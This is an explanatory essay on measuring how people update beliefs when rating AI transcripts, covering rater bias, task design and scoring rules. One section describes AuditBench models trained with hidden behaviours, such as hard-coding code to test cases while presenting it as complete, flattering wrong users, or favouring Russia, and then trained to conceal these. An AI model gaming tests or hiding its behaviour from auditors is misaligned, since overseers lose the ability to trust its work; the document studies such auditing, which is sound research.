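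BERT learned to distinguish fairly well between pairs that had changed people's estimates and pairs that hadn't. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the first answer was correct. The test was easier than it sounds, because the researchers drew its pairs from the two extremes of BERT's own earlier predictions.

BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one, which matches a pattern in the survey. People who react more to errors aren't necessarily prejudiced against AI, because an error can be stronger evidence of a model's quality than a correct answer. Suppose a good model is right 90% of the time and a poor one 60%. The poor model is then four times as likely as the good one to make an error, but the good model is only 1.5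 times as likely as the poor one to answer correctly.

To test how well such expectations would hold up, Vafa and colleagues put questions to eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4, and compared the results with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have. When right and wrong answers counted equally, a model's score was the average probability that these simulated people gave to the actual outcome. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and Alpaca lowest, at 0.466. Predicting 50% for every question would have scored 0.500.

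The better score for GPT-4 doesn't show that people understand it better. Someone who knew nothing about the models and gave every answer a 62% chance of being right would score 0.57 on a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.45 on one that is right 30% of the time.

In the paper's best-known finding, the ranking reverses when wrong answers count much more than right ones. In the strictest setting, a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, and GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca came first with 0.392. With these weights, the score is close to the average doubt people would have had about a model on the questions it got wrong. They would have given both models slightly more than a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The scores differ by only about one percentage point, estimated from 500 pairs of questions, which is weak evidence that stronger models mislead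 people more. The evidence is clearer that people would have been too confident in every model on the questions it got wrong.

In one case, survey participants who saw a correct answer to a question about the positions of players in a football team became more confident that a nearly identical question would be answered correctly. Llama-2 (70B) answered the first question correctly but got the second wrong.

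All eight models and the version of ChatGPT in the maths experiment date from 2023. Models have improved greatly since then, and Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalise differently as they learn more about AI. Raters today may therefore have different expectations, and a lab can ask them what they are.

### Being told what a chatbot wants

Raters may also have heard something about a model's motives. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023). According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers had randomly told each person that the chatbot cared about their wellbeing, had no motives, or was malicious and would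 try to deceive them. About half talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. Within each half, everyone used the same chatbot, whatever they had been told.

People didn't always believe what they were told about the chatbot. Of those told it was caring, 88% came to see it that way, and 79% of those told it had no motives agreed, but only 44% of those warned that it was malicious believed the warning. The ratings for GPT-3 changed as follows, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

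| Statement about the GPT-3 chatbot | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| It is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| It gave effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| It was repetitive | 5.20 | 5.70 | 5.37 |
| It often said things that did not make sense | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.88 |

The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be chance. Encouragingly, the descriptions changed the ratings of the chatbot's character more than reports of what it had said, though with about 53 people per group, the study could have missed a small effect. For ELIZA, none of these five ratings differed reliably between the groups, and people found it useless whatever they had heard about its motives.

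The higher trust in the caring group could occur without confirmation bias. People whom researchers have just told that a chatbot will try to deceive them have good reason to trust it less, even if they weigh every message correctly. The ratings of advice are more suggestive of bias, but the participants had different conversations, and nobody established how good the advice in each one was.

People's expectations may also have changed the conversations themselves. MIT News describes a feedback loop in which people who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more positively, and it replied more positively. The paper's supplementary statistics support a negative loop better than a positive one. Among people who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, both the users' and the chatbot's messages became more negative as the conversation went on. Among those who thought it was caring, the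 chatbot's messages became slightly more positive on one of two automated measures of sentiment, but the users' messages showed no upward trend on either. ELIZA's messages showed no reliable trend in any group.

These statistics group people by the motive they perceived, which they reported after the conversation. Someone whose conversation went badly may have concluded that the chatbot was manipulative, so we can't tell whether the belief affected the conversation or the conversation affected the belief. The ratings have the same problem. Trustworthiness ratings differed by 2.8 points between people who perceived a caring motive and those who perceived a manipulative one, about twice the difference between the randomly assigned groups. If beliefs do change conversations, auditors who question a model themselves could partly create the evidence they expect, unlike raters who read a finished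 transcript.

### A wrong theory or a biased reading

A wrong theory and confirmation bias both make people misjudge evidence. A rater with a wrong theory uses the wrong likelihood ratio whether or not the evidence agrees with their prior, while a rater with confirmation bias gives evidence more weight when it agrees.

Suppose the claim is that a model is reliable, and the evidence is one failure on an easy task. A reliable model fails such a task 10% of the time and an unreliable one 20%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5. A rater who applies human standards assumes 2% and 10%, which gives a ratio of 0.2. A rater with confirmation bias knows the right figures but, as in the earlier example, doubles the weight of evidence for what they already believe and halves the weight of evidence against it.

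| Rater | Belief that the model is reliable, from 0.80 | From 0.20 | Shifts in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right theory, no bias | 0.67 | 0.11 | −0.69 and −0.69 |
| Wrong theory, no bias | 0.44 | 0.05 | −1.61 and −1.61 |
| Right theory, confirmation bias | 0.74 | 0.06 | −0.35 and −1.39 |
| Wrong theory and confirmation bias | 0.64 | 0.01 | −0.80 and −3.22 |

A researcher who tested only people who doubted the model could hardly tell a wrong theory from confirmation bias, because doubters with these faults end at 0.05 and 0.06 respectively. Believers with a wrong theory end at 0.44, and those with confirmation bias end at 0.74. A believer with both faults ends at 0.64, close to the correct answer, because the errors partly cancel.

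After a failure, believers and doubters who hold the wrong theory revise their beliefs equally far in log odds. Confirmation bias would make doubters revise further after a failure and believers revise further after a success. A rater with the wrong theory might also overrate the model after it succeeds at a hard task, for the same reason that they underrated it after it failed an easy one.

The results of the maths experiment are consistent with people holding a wrong theory about ChatGPT, because the difficulty of the question affected how much they revised their expectations. The experiment doesn't rule out confirmation bias, since people who expected ChatGPT to do well could have discounted every failure by half and still reacted more strongly to failures on easy questions. Testing for confirmation bias would require comparing people with high and low initial expectations who saw the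 same result.

Even this comparison can mislead if people bring their own priors. Someone who uses AI models every day may think highly of them and also know that they fail at easy things. After a model fails an easy task, this person will change their mind less than a newcomer who expects little from AI, and so will seem biased despite understanding the models better. Assigning priors at random helps with this problem, as it does with doubts about who wrote a log. Researchers can also ask raters beforehand how often a reliable and an unreliable model would fail the task, then compare each rater's change of opinion with the likelihood ratio their answers imply.

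## Building a sequential rating task with known answers

An experimenter who assigns priors at random can compare groups of raters. To measure a particular rater's error, they also need to know which model wrote the transcripts and how strongly each transcript points to that model. They can know both in a task with two models, A and B. The experimenter picks one model at random, shows raters its transcripts one at a time, and asks after each one how likely it is that model A wrote them.

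### Two models and a claim that can be settled

The claim "This is the model we trained to fake its solutions" suits such a task because it has a definite answer that the experimenter knows. Two people can agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether to call it deceptive, so "This model is deceptive" is a poor claim to use.

Researchers can make such a model by training it to show the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. Models trained to hard-code respond to a programming problem that has no solution by writing code tailored to the test cases and presenting it as a complete answer. Other models agree with users who are wrong, or subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests.

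The researchers trained Llama to show each behaviour in two ways. In one, they had a Claude model act out the behaviour in conversations, then trained Llama on 3,000 of these and 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, they trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the behaviour had been discovered. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again, by one of two methods, not to disclose it, which produced four versions of each behaviour.

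Any of these could be model A. For model B, a Llama trained in the same way on a different behaviour is a safer choice than the original Llama, because training can also change a model's tone, and raters might learn to spot that instead of the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models keep the quirks of the original, so an odd transcript may not come from the planted behaviour. If both models are trained from the same original, these quirks should be about equally common in both, which makes them a good source of ambiguous transcripts.

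Using more than one version of model A is also worthwhile, because raters who struggle with one version might do well with another. An automated investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged across its tools. Raters can't repeat an audit after learning the answer, a limit that Sheshadri and colleagues mention for human teams, so each new round needs a new pair of models unless the experimenter withholds the answers until the end.

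### Measuring the likelihood ratios

The experimenter next needs to know how often each model produces each kind of transcript. *AuditBench* tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour. A language model scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour, and a score of 5 or more out of 10 counted as showing it. All the trained models showed their behaviour more than the original Llama did.

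Fifty scenarios are enough to show that the training worked but too few to estimate a likelihood ratio precisely. If model A shows the behaviour in 30 of 50 transcripts and model B in 15 of 50, the estimated ratio is 2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 3.2. With 500 scenarios for each model and the same rates, the interval would be about 1.7 to 2.3.

The rates also apply only to the scenarios that produced them. A model that hard-codes answers to 60% of impossible problems may never do so in ordinary work, so raters should see transcripts from the same scenarios. People may also disagree with the language model about what counts as hard-coding, so several people should label a sample of the transcripts without knowing which model wrote each one.

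Suppose these labellers can't agree on how to label a fifth of each model's transcripts, perhaps because the code passes the tests but is too tangled for them to tell why. Of the remaining transcripts, 60% of model A's and 30% of model B's show the behaviour.

| Kind of transcript | Share of model A's transcripts | Share of model B's transcripts | Likelihood ratio for model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the behaviour | 48% | 24% | 2 |
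| Does not show it | 32% | 56% | 0.57 |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 20% | 1 |

Ambiguous transcripts have a ratio of 1 only because they are equally common in both models. If 25% of model A's transcripts and 20% of model B's were ambiguous, an ambiguous transcript would have a ratio of 1.25, and a rater would be right to lean towards model A after reading one.

### Giving raters a prior

One option suggested earlier is to tell raters what share of a pool of models is model A. If these statements are true, raters who are told the share is high will mostly read model A's transcripts and the others will mostly read model B's, which makes it harder to compare how the two groups interpret the same text.

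The experimenter can give raters different priors for the same transcripts without lying to anyone. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose model A or model B, then gives each rater a private tip that names the right model three times in four. Raters who know how the tip works should start with a 0.75 probability that it's model A if the tip names A, and 0.25 if it names B.

Raters should state their starting probability before they read the first transcript. A rater who got the tip for model A but answers 0.60 has either misunderstood the tip or doesn't believe it, and the experimenter should measure later changes from 0.60.

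It's better to use the transcript sequences as they come than to select them so that every rater reads, say, two of each kind. In unselected sequences, the correct change in log odds depends only on the kind of transcript a rater has just read. A sequence with two of each kind is somewhat more likely to come from model A, so if the experimenter kept only those, the correct starting probabilities would be 0.30 and 0.80 instead of 0.25 and 0.75.

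### The correct path through six transcripts

One possible sequence contains two transcripts of each kind. The table shows the correct probability of model A after each transcript, along with the answers of a biased rater. Like the agent that stores its guesses, this rater takes every ambiguous transcript as support for whichever model currently seems more likely.

| Transcript | Correct, from 0.25 | Correct, from 0.75 | Biased, from 0.25 | Biased, from 0.75 |
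|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: shows the behaviour | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 2: ambiguous | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| 3: does not show it | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 4: ambiguous | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 5: shows the behaviour | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 6: does not show it | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.94 |

Each transcript that shows the behaviour doubles the odds, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 4/7. The correct paths rise and fall together and end close to where they began, 0.49 apart, while the biased raters' paths end 0.82 apart.

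The difference comes entirely from transcripts 2 and 4, which is why the ambiguous items are useful. Raters should leave their answer unchanged after reading them, whatever their prior or skill at arithmetic. An experimenter who asked only for a final answer would see that the biased raters were too far apart, but not on which transcripts they had gone wrong.

### Exact ratios or real transcripts

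An experimenter could avoid estimating ratios by replacing the transcripts with artificial signals. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2024) did this with 118 people at a university. Participants saw a grid of 100 black and white squares, where each white square stood for a successful project. A computer picked one square at random, so the share of white squares was the prior. Participants stated the probability that the chosen project was a success, saw the result of a test they knew was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and stated the probability again. They could earn $3 for an answer within 3 percentage points of the correct one.

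The 60% test has a ratio of exactly 1.5 and the 80% test a ratio of exactly 4, so the right answers are known. But a result marked "positive" leaves nothing to interpret. An experiment like this can show that people give evidence the wrong weight, but not that they see something in a transcript that isn't there.

Real transcripts allow that kind of misreading, but their ratios are only estimates. Each ratio is also estimated for a category of transcripts, while raters read a particular text. The labellers might have ignored a turn of phrase that Model A picked up from its training conversations. A rater who notices it has good reason to change their rating after a transcript that the experimenter calls ambiguous, and the experimenter would wrongly mark this as a mistake.

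A pilot can catch much of this. People who get no tip, and so have a prior of 0.50, read the ambiguous transcripts and guess which model wrote each one. If clearly more than half of their guesses are right, the transcripts contain clues and the experimenter needs different transcripts.

Real transcripts are better for a study of how people read transcripts, even though they are less precise than artificial signals. Raters can also do a few rounds with artificial signals to show how each rater handles evidence of undisputed strength.

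### Telling raters the ratios

The grid experiment shows why such a baseline matters. Participants knew every number they needed and had no stake in whether a project succeeded, yet they changed their answers far too little. When they had seen the grid for only a quarter of a second, they gave the test result about 35% of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. When they had up to 30 seconds, enough to count the squares, they gave it about 24%, and 41 of the 118 never changed their answers.

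Chan and colleagues conclude that people who are more confident in their prior respond less to new evidence. But everyone did the quick rounds before the slow ones, so boredom or fatigue could explain part of the difference.

Participants weren't aware of the problem. In the slow rounds, their average confidence that an updated answer was within 3 points of the correct one was 73 percentage points higher than the share of answers that were actually that close. Asking raters how sure they are is therefore unlikely to identify those who are bad at the arithmetic.

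Raters who update probabilities incorrectly can appear to have confirmation bias. Chan and colleagues found that people changed their estimates by about the same number of percentage points whatever their prior. A rater who always moves by ten points would go from 0.75 to 0.85 after agreeing evidence, a change of 0.64 in log odds, and to 0.65 after opposing evidence, a change of 0.48. On the log-odds scale, they seem to give agreeing evidence a third more weight, although they have read all of it correctly. This rater would not change their estimate after an ambiguous transcript, but a rater who reads their own belief into it would.

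Telling raters the ratios therefore tests mainly whether they can combine numbers. If the experimenter withholds the ratios, raters have to rely on their own ideas about how the two models behave, so the task also tests those ideas. A rater who treats one hard-coded answer as near-proof of model A may just have a wrong theory, so the experimenter should compare groups given different tips instead of marking single answers against the table.

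There is a useful option in between, and a lab with enough raters could assign them at random to three versions of the task:

- Raters see the label and the ratio for each transcript, so they only have to do the arithmetic.
- Raters see the table of ratios but decide for themselves which kind each transcript is, so they also have to interpret it.
- Raters see only the transcripts and a description of the two models, so they also have to guess how often each model would write such a thing.

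If the ratings of people given different tips diverge on ambiguous transcripts in the second version but not in the first, the difference comes from how they read the transcripts. If the ratings diverge in the first version too, some raters are ignoring a ratio of 1 printed on the screen, and the experimenter should check that they understood the instructions. Chan and colleagues included an all-black grid for this purpose, and 115 of the 118 participants correctly gave it a probability of about zero. A transcript that only model A could have written would serve the same purpose.

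### Order and contrast

Showing transcripts one at a time also creates a problem, because each one can affect how a rater judges the next. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn examined three crowdsourced datasets in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* and found clear evidence of effects in both directions. A poor item could raise the next item's score (contrast) or lower it (assimilation).

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) includes an annotator's account of a contrast effect. After several subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and so rated the next text as more objective. This is one person's recollection, but it's easy to imagine an auditor doing the same after five blatant cases of hard-coding.

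*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) studied such effects with circles. Online workers saw ten circles one at a time and scored each by which tenth of the whole set its size fell in, from 1 for the smallest to 10 for the largest. They couldn't go back. Half of the 50 workers saw five small circles and then five large ones, and gave the large ones an average score of 8.99. The other half saw the five large circles twice, and gave them an average of 6.78 the second time.

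Most of that gap results from following the instructions correctly, not from a contrast effect. Perfect answers for the last five circles would average 8 in the first group, where those circles were the top half of the set, and 5.5 in the second, where they were typical of the set. The better evidence of an order effect is that the second group's ratings of the same five circles averaged 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second, though accurate ratings would have been the same both times.

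Wang and Pananjady propose a model of how this happens. A rater compares each item with those already seen, and an item that ranks r-th from the bottom among the t items so far gets a score of r/(t+1). The first item gets 1/2 because there is nothing to compare it with. They prove that this is the best way to estimate where each item will rank for someone who knows nothing about the set and wants to keep squared errors small. An order effect can therefore be a sensible response to missing information. A lab can supply some of that information by showing raters examples from the whole range before they start.

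Suppose a rater scores five transcripts for evasiveness. Ranked from least to most evasive, the transcripts are shown in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2. Under the model, their scores are 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.33. The last transcript is more evasive than the first but gets a lower score because it follows three that are more evasive still. When Wang and Pananjady showed circles in this order to 50 workers, 25 correctly remembered at the end that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had not scored it higher.

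Their correction runs the model backwards, from scores to ranks. A score of 0.33 on the fifth item is 2/6, meaning the rater thought it ranked second from the bottom, so the correction inserts it just above the first item. In this example, the correction recovers the true order. It can also account for raters' earlier experience by treating it as a number of items already seen, and it then changes the scores less.

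The correction did better than the raw scores on this awkward order. But when the researchers used all 120 orders of five circles, the raw scores did well and the correction made them worse, especially if it assumed little experience. Wang and Pananjady recommend using the correction to prompt a second look at the scores, not to replace them. In the two-model task, it could help with side ratings such as evasiveness. It can't correct the main answers, because the probability that a model is model A isn't a rank among transcripts.

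### Anchoring on a number

Showing raters a number can also influence their ratings. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), 77 crowdworkers rated chatbot replies in 50 conversations for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. Some also saw a reference reply with a score of 100. When workers rated both qualities on one screen, the average rating was 72.94 with the reference and 58.92 without it. When each quality had its own screen, the averages were 69.02 and 61.25.

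The higher ratings fit anchoring, but the text of the reference reply could also explain them. A score of 60 has no fixed meaning on a scale with no limits and no reference, and the reply showed people what 100 stood for. Santhanam and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the number from that of the text. The experiment also shows why agreement is a poor sign of accuracy. Raters who saw the reference agreed more with each other in three of the four comparisons, as we would expect if the same number had shifted all their ratings in the same direction.

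Several things in the two-model task could anchor raters' answers. Raters shouldn't see a classifier's score or another rater's answer. A slider should have no starting position, since one that starts at 50 suggests an answer. Raters' own previous answers may also anchor them, so the form shouldn't display those. A separate group can answer only once, at the end, to show whether repeated questions change the answers.

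If the tip includes the 75% figure, raters may also anchor on it. They would then stay near 0.75 whatever they read, which would look like conservatism rather than confirmation bias.

The order of the questions also matters. Raters can be asked several questions about an *AuditBench*-style transcript, such as whether the code is hard-coded and whether the model meant to mislead. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, and 39.3% when asked about offensive language first. In the two-model task, raters should give the probability first, because a rater who has just had to label an unclear transcript "hard-coded" may treat that label as evidence.

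### Separating order effects from confirmation bias

Varying the first few items can test for primacy, the extra influence of whatever comes first. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten AI suggestions for figures from company reports, and randomly made the first three all correct or all wrong. They measured attitudes to AI a week earlier so that the questions would be less likely to influence the work. This design can show that the opening items matter, but three errors are real evidence that an AI makes mistakes, so someone who trusts it less afterwards may simply have learned from them.

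To isolate the effect of order, both groups have to see the same items. In the two-model task, half the raters can read the six transcripts in the table's order and half in reverse. Order doesn't change the final probabilities, which are 0.30 and 0.80 under Bayes' rule and 0.12 and 0.94 for the biased raters in the table. But whichever tip they had, raters who give too much weight to early transcripts will end higher in the original order, which starts with a transcript that shows the behaviour, than in the reverse order, which starts with one that doesn't.

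The separation is this clear only because no rater's belief crosses 0.50 during the sequence. When priors are closer to 0.50, confirmation bias can itself produce an order effect, as it did with the rearranged twelve signals. This is a reason to choose priors well away from 0.50 and to keep the sequences short.

Contrast remains when the order is reversed, because each transcript still has a neighbour. To address it, the experimenter can put the ambiguous transcript second and vary what comes before it. The table shows how far each choice would shift a rater's log odds under three separate effects, each with an invented size of 0.2.

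| Tip and previous transcript | Contrast | Assimilation | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, behaviour shown | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Model A, behaviour not shown | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Model B, behaviour shown | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Model B, behaviour not shown | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Contrast and assimilation depend on the previous transcript, while confirmation bias depends on the tip. If the experimenter averages ratings over both kinds of previous transcript, contrast and assimilation cancel out, and any remaining difference between raters given different tips points to confirmation bias.

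Raters can also grow stricter or more tired during a session. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, checked for this with random order and hidden repeats. One of its two annotators labelled 5.6% of items from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, done on a different day. Because the items came in random order, the change affected all groups of items alike, so it affected comparisons between groups less than the percentages.

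The repeated items measured random error. One annotator kept the same label on 61 of the 80 repeats and the other on 67, and their few changes to and from "annoying" happened about equally often in each direction. In the two-model task, a transcript repeated within a round adds no new evidence, and a rater who recognises it should ignore it. Repeats should therefore go in the side ratings or in a later round.

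If a lab has few raters, it can use only the first step of the sequence. Each rater gets a tip, reads one ambiguous transcript, and answers. Raters can't contrast the transcript with an earlier one and don't have time to get tired, and those with different tips should stay exactly where they started. But a single transcript can't show whether small misreadings build up.

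## Paying raters to report their true probability

The two-model task measures confirmation bias from the probabilities that raters report, so it works only if raters report what they believe. An unpaid confidence slider gives them little reason to. They may report 0.60 for a colleague's model when they believe 0.80, because a higher figure feels like an accusation. They may stay near the middle out of caution, or choose 0.70 out of habit for anything that seems fairly likely.

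In *Experimental methods*, a survey of ways to measure beliefs, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) warn that people who earn nothing for accuracy may settle for a default or a salient number such as 0, 0.5 or 1. They may also distort their answers to justify something they did earlier, which is a particular problem here because it would look just like confirmation bias in the data. A rater who called a model deceptive after the first transcript may keep reporting a high probability to avoid looking foolish, even if later transcripts have changed their mind.

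Economists try to elicit honest reports with incentive-compatible payment, under which a rater expects to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. Such a rule encourages honesty but doesn't guarantee accuracy. A rater who has misread a transcript and believes the probability is 0.90 should report 0.90, which is useful to an experimenter who wants to measure the misreading.

### The quadratic scoring rule

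The most obvious payment rule doesn't work because it can reward raters for claiming more certainty than they have. Suppose a lab pays $1 minus the distance between the report and the truth, where the truth is 1 if model A wrote the transcripts and 0 if model B did. A rater who believes 0.70 and reports 0.70 earns $0.70 if model A wrote them and $0.30 if model B did, so they expect $0.58 on average. If they report 1.00 instead, they expect $0.70.

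The quadratic scoring rule, which Brier published in 1950, squares the distance. A rater who reports q earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it was model A and 1 − q² if it was model B. If the rater's true belief is p, their average pay is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The report q appears only in the last term, which is smallest when q equals p. A rater therefore expects to earn the most by reporting their true belief, whatever it is. The table shows the pay for a rater who believes the probability is 0.70.

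| Report | Pay if it was model A | Pay if it was model B | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Small misreports cost a rater very little. The loss is the square of the error, so on a $1 scale, a 10-point misreport costs one cent and a 5-point misreport costs a quarter of a cent. Many people would pay a cent to avoid accusing a colleague's model of deception. To make a 10-point misreport cost $1, the lab would have to offer $100 for each report.

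A different payment formula won't fix this. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, shows that any other rule that rewards honest reporting and has the same minimum and maximum payment penalizes small misreports less than the quadratic rule does for at least some beliefs.

### Risk aversion and paying in chances

The algebra assumes that raters care only about their average pay. A risk-averse rater may prefer a certain $0.75 to a gamble between $0.91 and $0.51, even though the gamble pays more on average. Economists often model risk aversion by assuming that satisfaction grows with the square root of money. Under that assumption, a rater who believes the probability is 0.70 would do best to report about 0.65, understating their confidence.

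The binarized scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed in 2013, pays raters in chances of winning a fixed prize. The formula stays the same, but a score of 0.91 now means a 91% chance of winning, say, $8. Because the only possible outcomes are $8 and nothing, a cautious rater has no safer middle amount to aim for. They should maximise their overall chance of winning, which means reporting their true belief.

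To see this, though, raters have to combine two layers of chance. A rater who believes the probability is 0.70 must work out that a 70% chance of a 91% chance, plus a 30% chance of a 51% chance, comes to 79%.

The matching-probability method avoids this calculation. Edi Karni published a version in 2009, though Charness and colleagues trace the idea to the 1970s. The rater goes down a list of choices between two bets. One bet pays $8 if model A wrote the transcripts. The other pays $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. A rater who believes there is a 70% chance that model A wrote the transcripts should take the bet on model A until the stated chance reaches 70%, then switch. The experimenter draws one row at random and settles the bet the rater chose there.

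According to Healy, the rater needs only to choose the bet they prefer in each row. But the method penalizes misreports even less than the binarized rule does. A rater who believes 0.70 but claims 0.80 would keep the bet on model A in rows 71 to 80, where the stated chance was better. This lowers their overall chance of winning by half a percentage point, compared with one point under the binarized rule.

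Charness and colleagues point out that some people prefer known odds to unknown ones, which is another problem when the bet is about an AI model. Such a rater would switch to the stated chances before 70% and seem less sure than they are that it was model A. They would also switch early if asked about model B, so the experimenter can detect the problem by asking some raters about model A and others about model B, then checking whether the two average answers add up to less than 100%.

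People may also prefer bets that depend on their own ability. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli estimate that this preference led participants using matching probabilities to report beliefs about themselves that were 18% higher than their true ones. It is therefore safer to ask raters for the probability that model A wrote a transcript than for the probability that their own verdict is right.

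### What happens when people see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule makes people honest in practice. The experimenters told undergraduates the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, such as 3 in 10, and asked them to report that chance. The students gave an updated estimate after seeing one ball from the chosen urn, and another after seeing a second ball. They did this for ten rounds, with a prize of $8.

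The first answer in each round is the most useful, because participants only had to repeat a number they had just read. Danz and colleagues counted any other number as a false report. They told everyone that an accurate guess gave the best chance of winning, and randomly varied what else participants knew about the payment. About 60 people took part in each version.

| What participants knew about their pay | False reports | False reports when the chance was not 50% | Reports that moved towards 50% when the chance was not 50% |
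|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for every answer | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A short description of how the prize draw worked | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that accuracy gave the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Seeing the exact incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. The gap between the first and last rows is about 20 points, more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The false reports weren't misclicks either, since they were off by about 17 points on average in the version with full figures.

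Misreporting can look attractive because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. Someone who knows that the chance of red is 80% can answer 70% instead. This lowers their chance of winning by 5 points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 points if it is blue. But red is four times as likely, so the average loss is 4 points and the average gain is only 3. Some participants explained afterwards that they had answered 50% because it guaranteed them a 75% chance of the prize.

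Other versions of the experiment support this explanation. When participants started without the figures but learned after each round what chance their answers had earned, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the same pairs of chances as lottery tickets, without mentioning beliefs. Most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning, and they erred towards safer pairs more often than riskier ones.

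The figures also affected harder judgments. After participants had seen balls from the urn, they sometimes answered exactly 50% even though the correct answer was well away from 50%. They did this in 11.6% of such cases when they had seen the figures, and in 2.9% when they hadn't. Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the reason, as people's attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. The quadratic rule, with payment in money, had a similar problem.

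Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition to show how this could mislead researchers. Among participants who hadn't seen the figures, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women of winning a tournament. Among those who had, the gap was 4 points. This is weaker evidence than the urn experiments because, with 142 participants, the 11-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of about 8 points, so chance could explain it.

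For raters of transcripts, a pull towards 0.50 would shrink the difference between groups given opposite tips. It could also hide confirmation bias. Suppose an unbiased rater believes the probability is 0.75 but always reports a number a quarter of the way from their belief to 0.50. Their reported log odds rise by 0.41 after a transcript that doubles the odds and fall by 0.49 after one that halves them. Without the pull, both changes would be 0.69. The rater therefore seems to give about a fifth more weight to opposing evidence than to supporting evidence. A mildly biased rater who reported this way could seem unbiased.

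### Formal rules or simple instructions

Everyone in the urn experiments was working for a prize, so the experiments don't show whether payment is better than no payment. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule and a matching-probability method with simply asking people, using beliefs that the experimenters had given them. The paid methods took more time and effort and didn't clearly improve accuracy. Errors were systematically larger under the binarized rule than with no payment, and somewhat larger under matching probabilities. Being good at reasoning about probability helped people with matching probabilities but not with the binarized rule.

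This agrees with the earlier survey, in which Charness and colleagues concluded that complex payment rules don't systematically beat asking people without paying them. They suspected that simple rules would do better than both but found few studies that tested this.

The case for dropping payment is weaker for raters of transcripts. A rater may want to be polite about a model or stick to an earlier verdict, and experiments with urns and given probabilities leave out most of the motives that payment is supposed to counter. Reading a long transcript closely also takes much more effort than repeating a given probability, and payment might encourage raters to make that effort. 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* reports that participants who found the matching probabilities method difficult often put in more effort, which made them more accurate.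 The same did not happen with the binarized rule.

A sensible compromise is to use a formal rule but explain it simply. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding the incentives from participants, since the point of an incentive is that people respond to it. However, their short description of the draw gave results close to those of the version with no details. The computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 100. If the urn is red, participants win when their answer is above the smaller number, and if it is blue, they win when their answer is below the larger one. This gives the same chances of winning as the binarized rule, without a table of figures that could pull answers towards 50%. A lab can use the same wording for model A and model B, and offer the full figures at the end to anyone who asks. Only one of the 60 participants who got no details asked for them.

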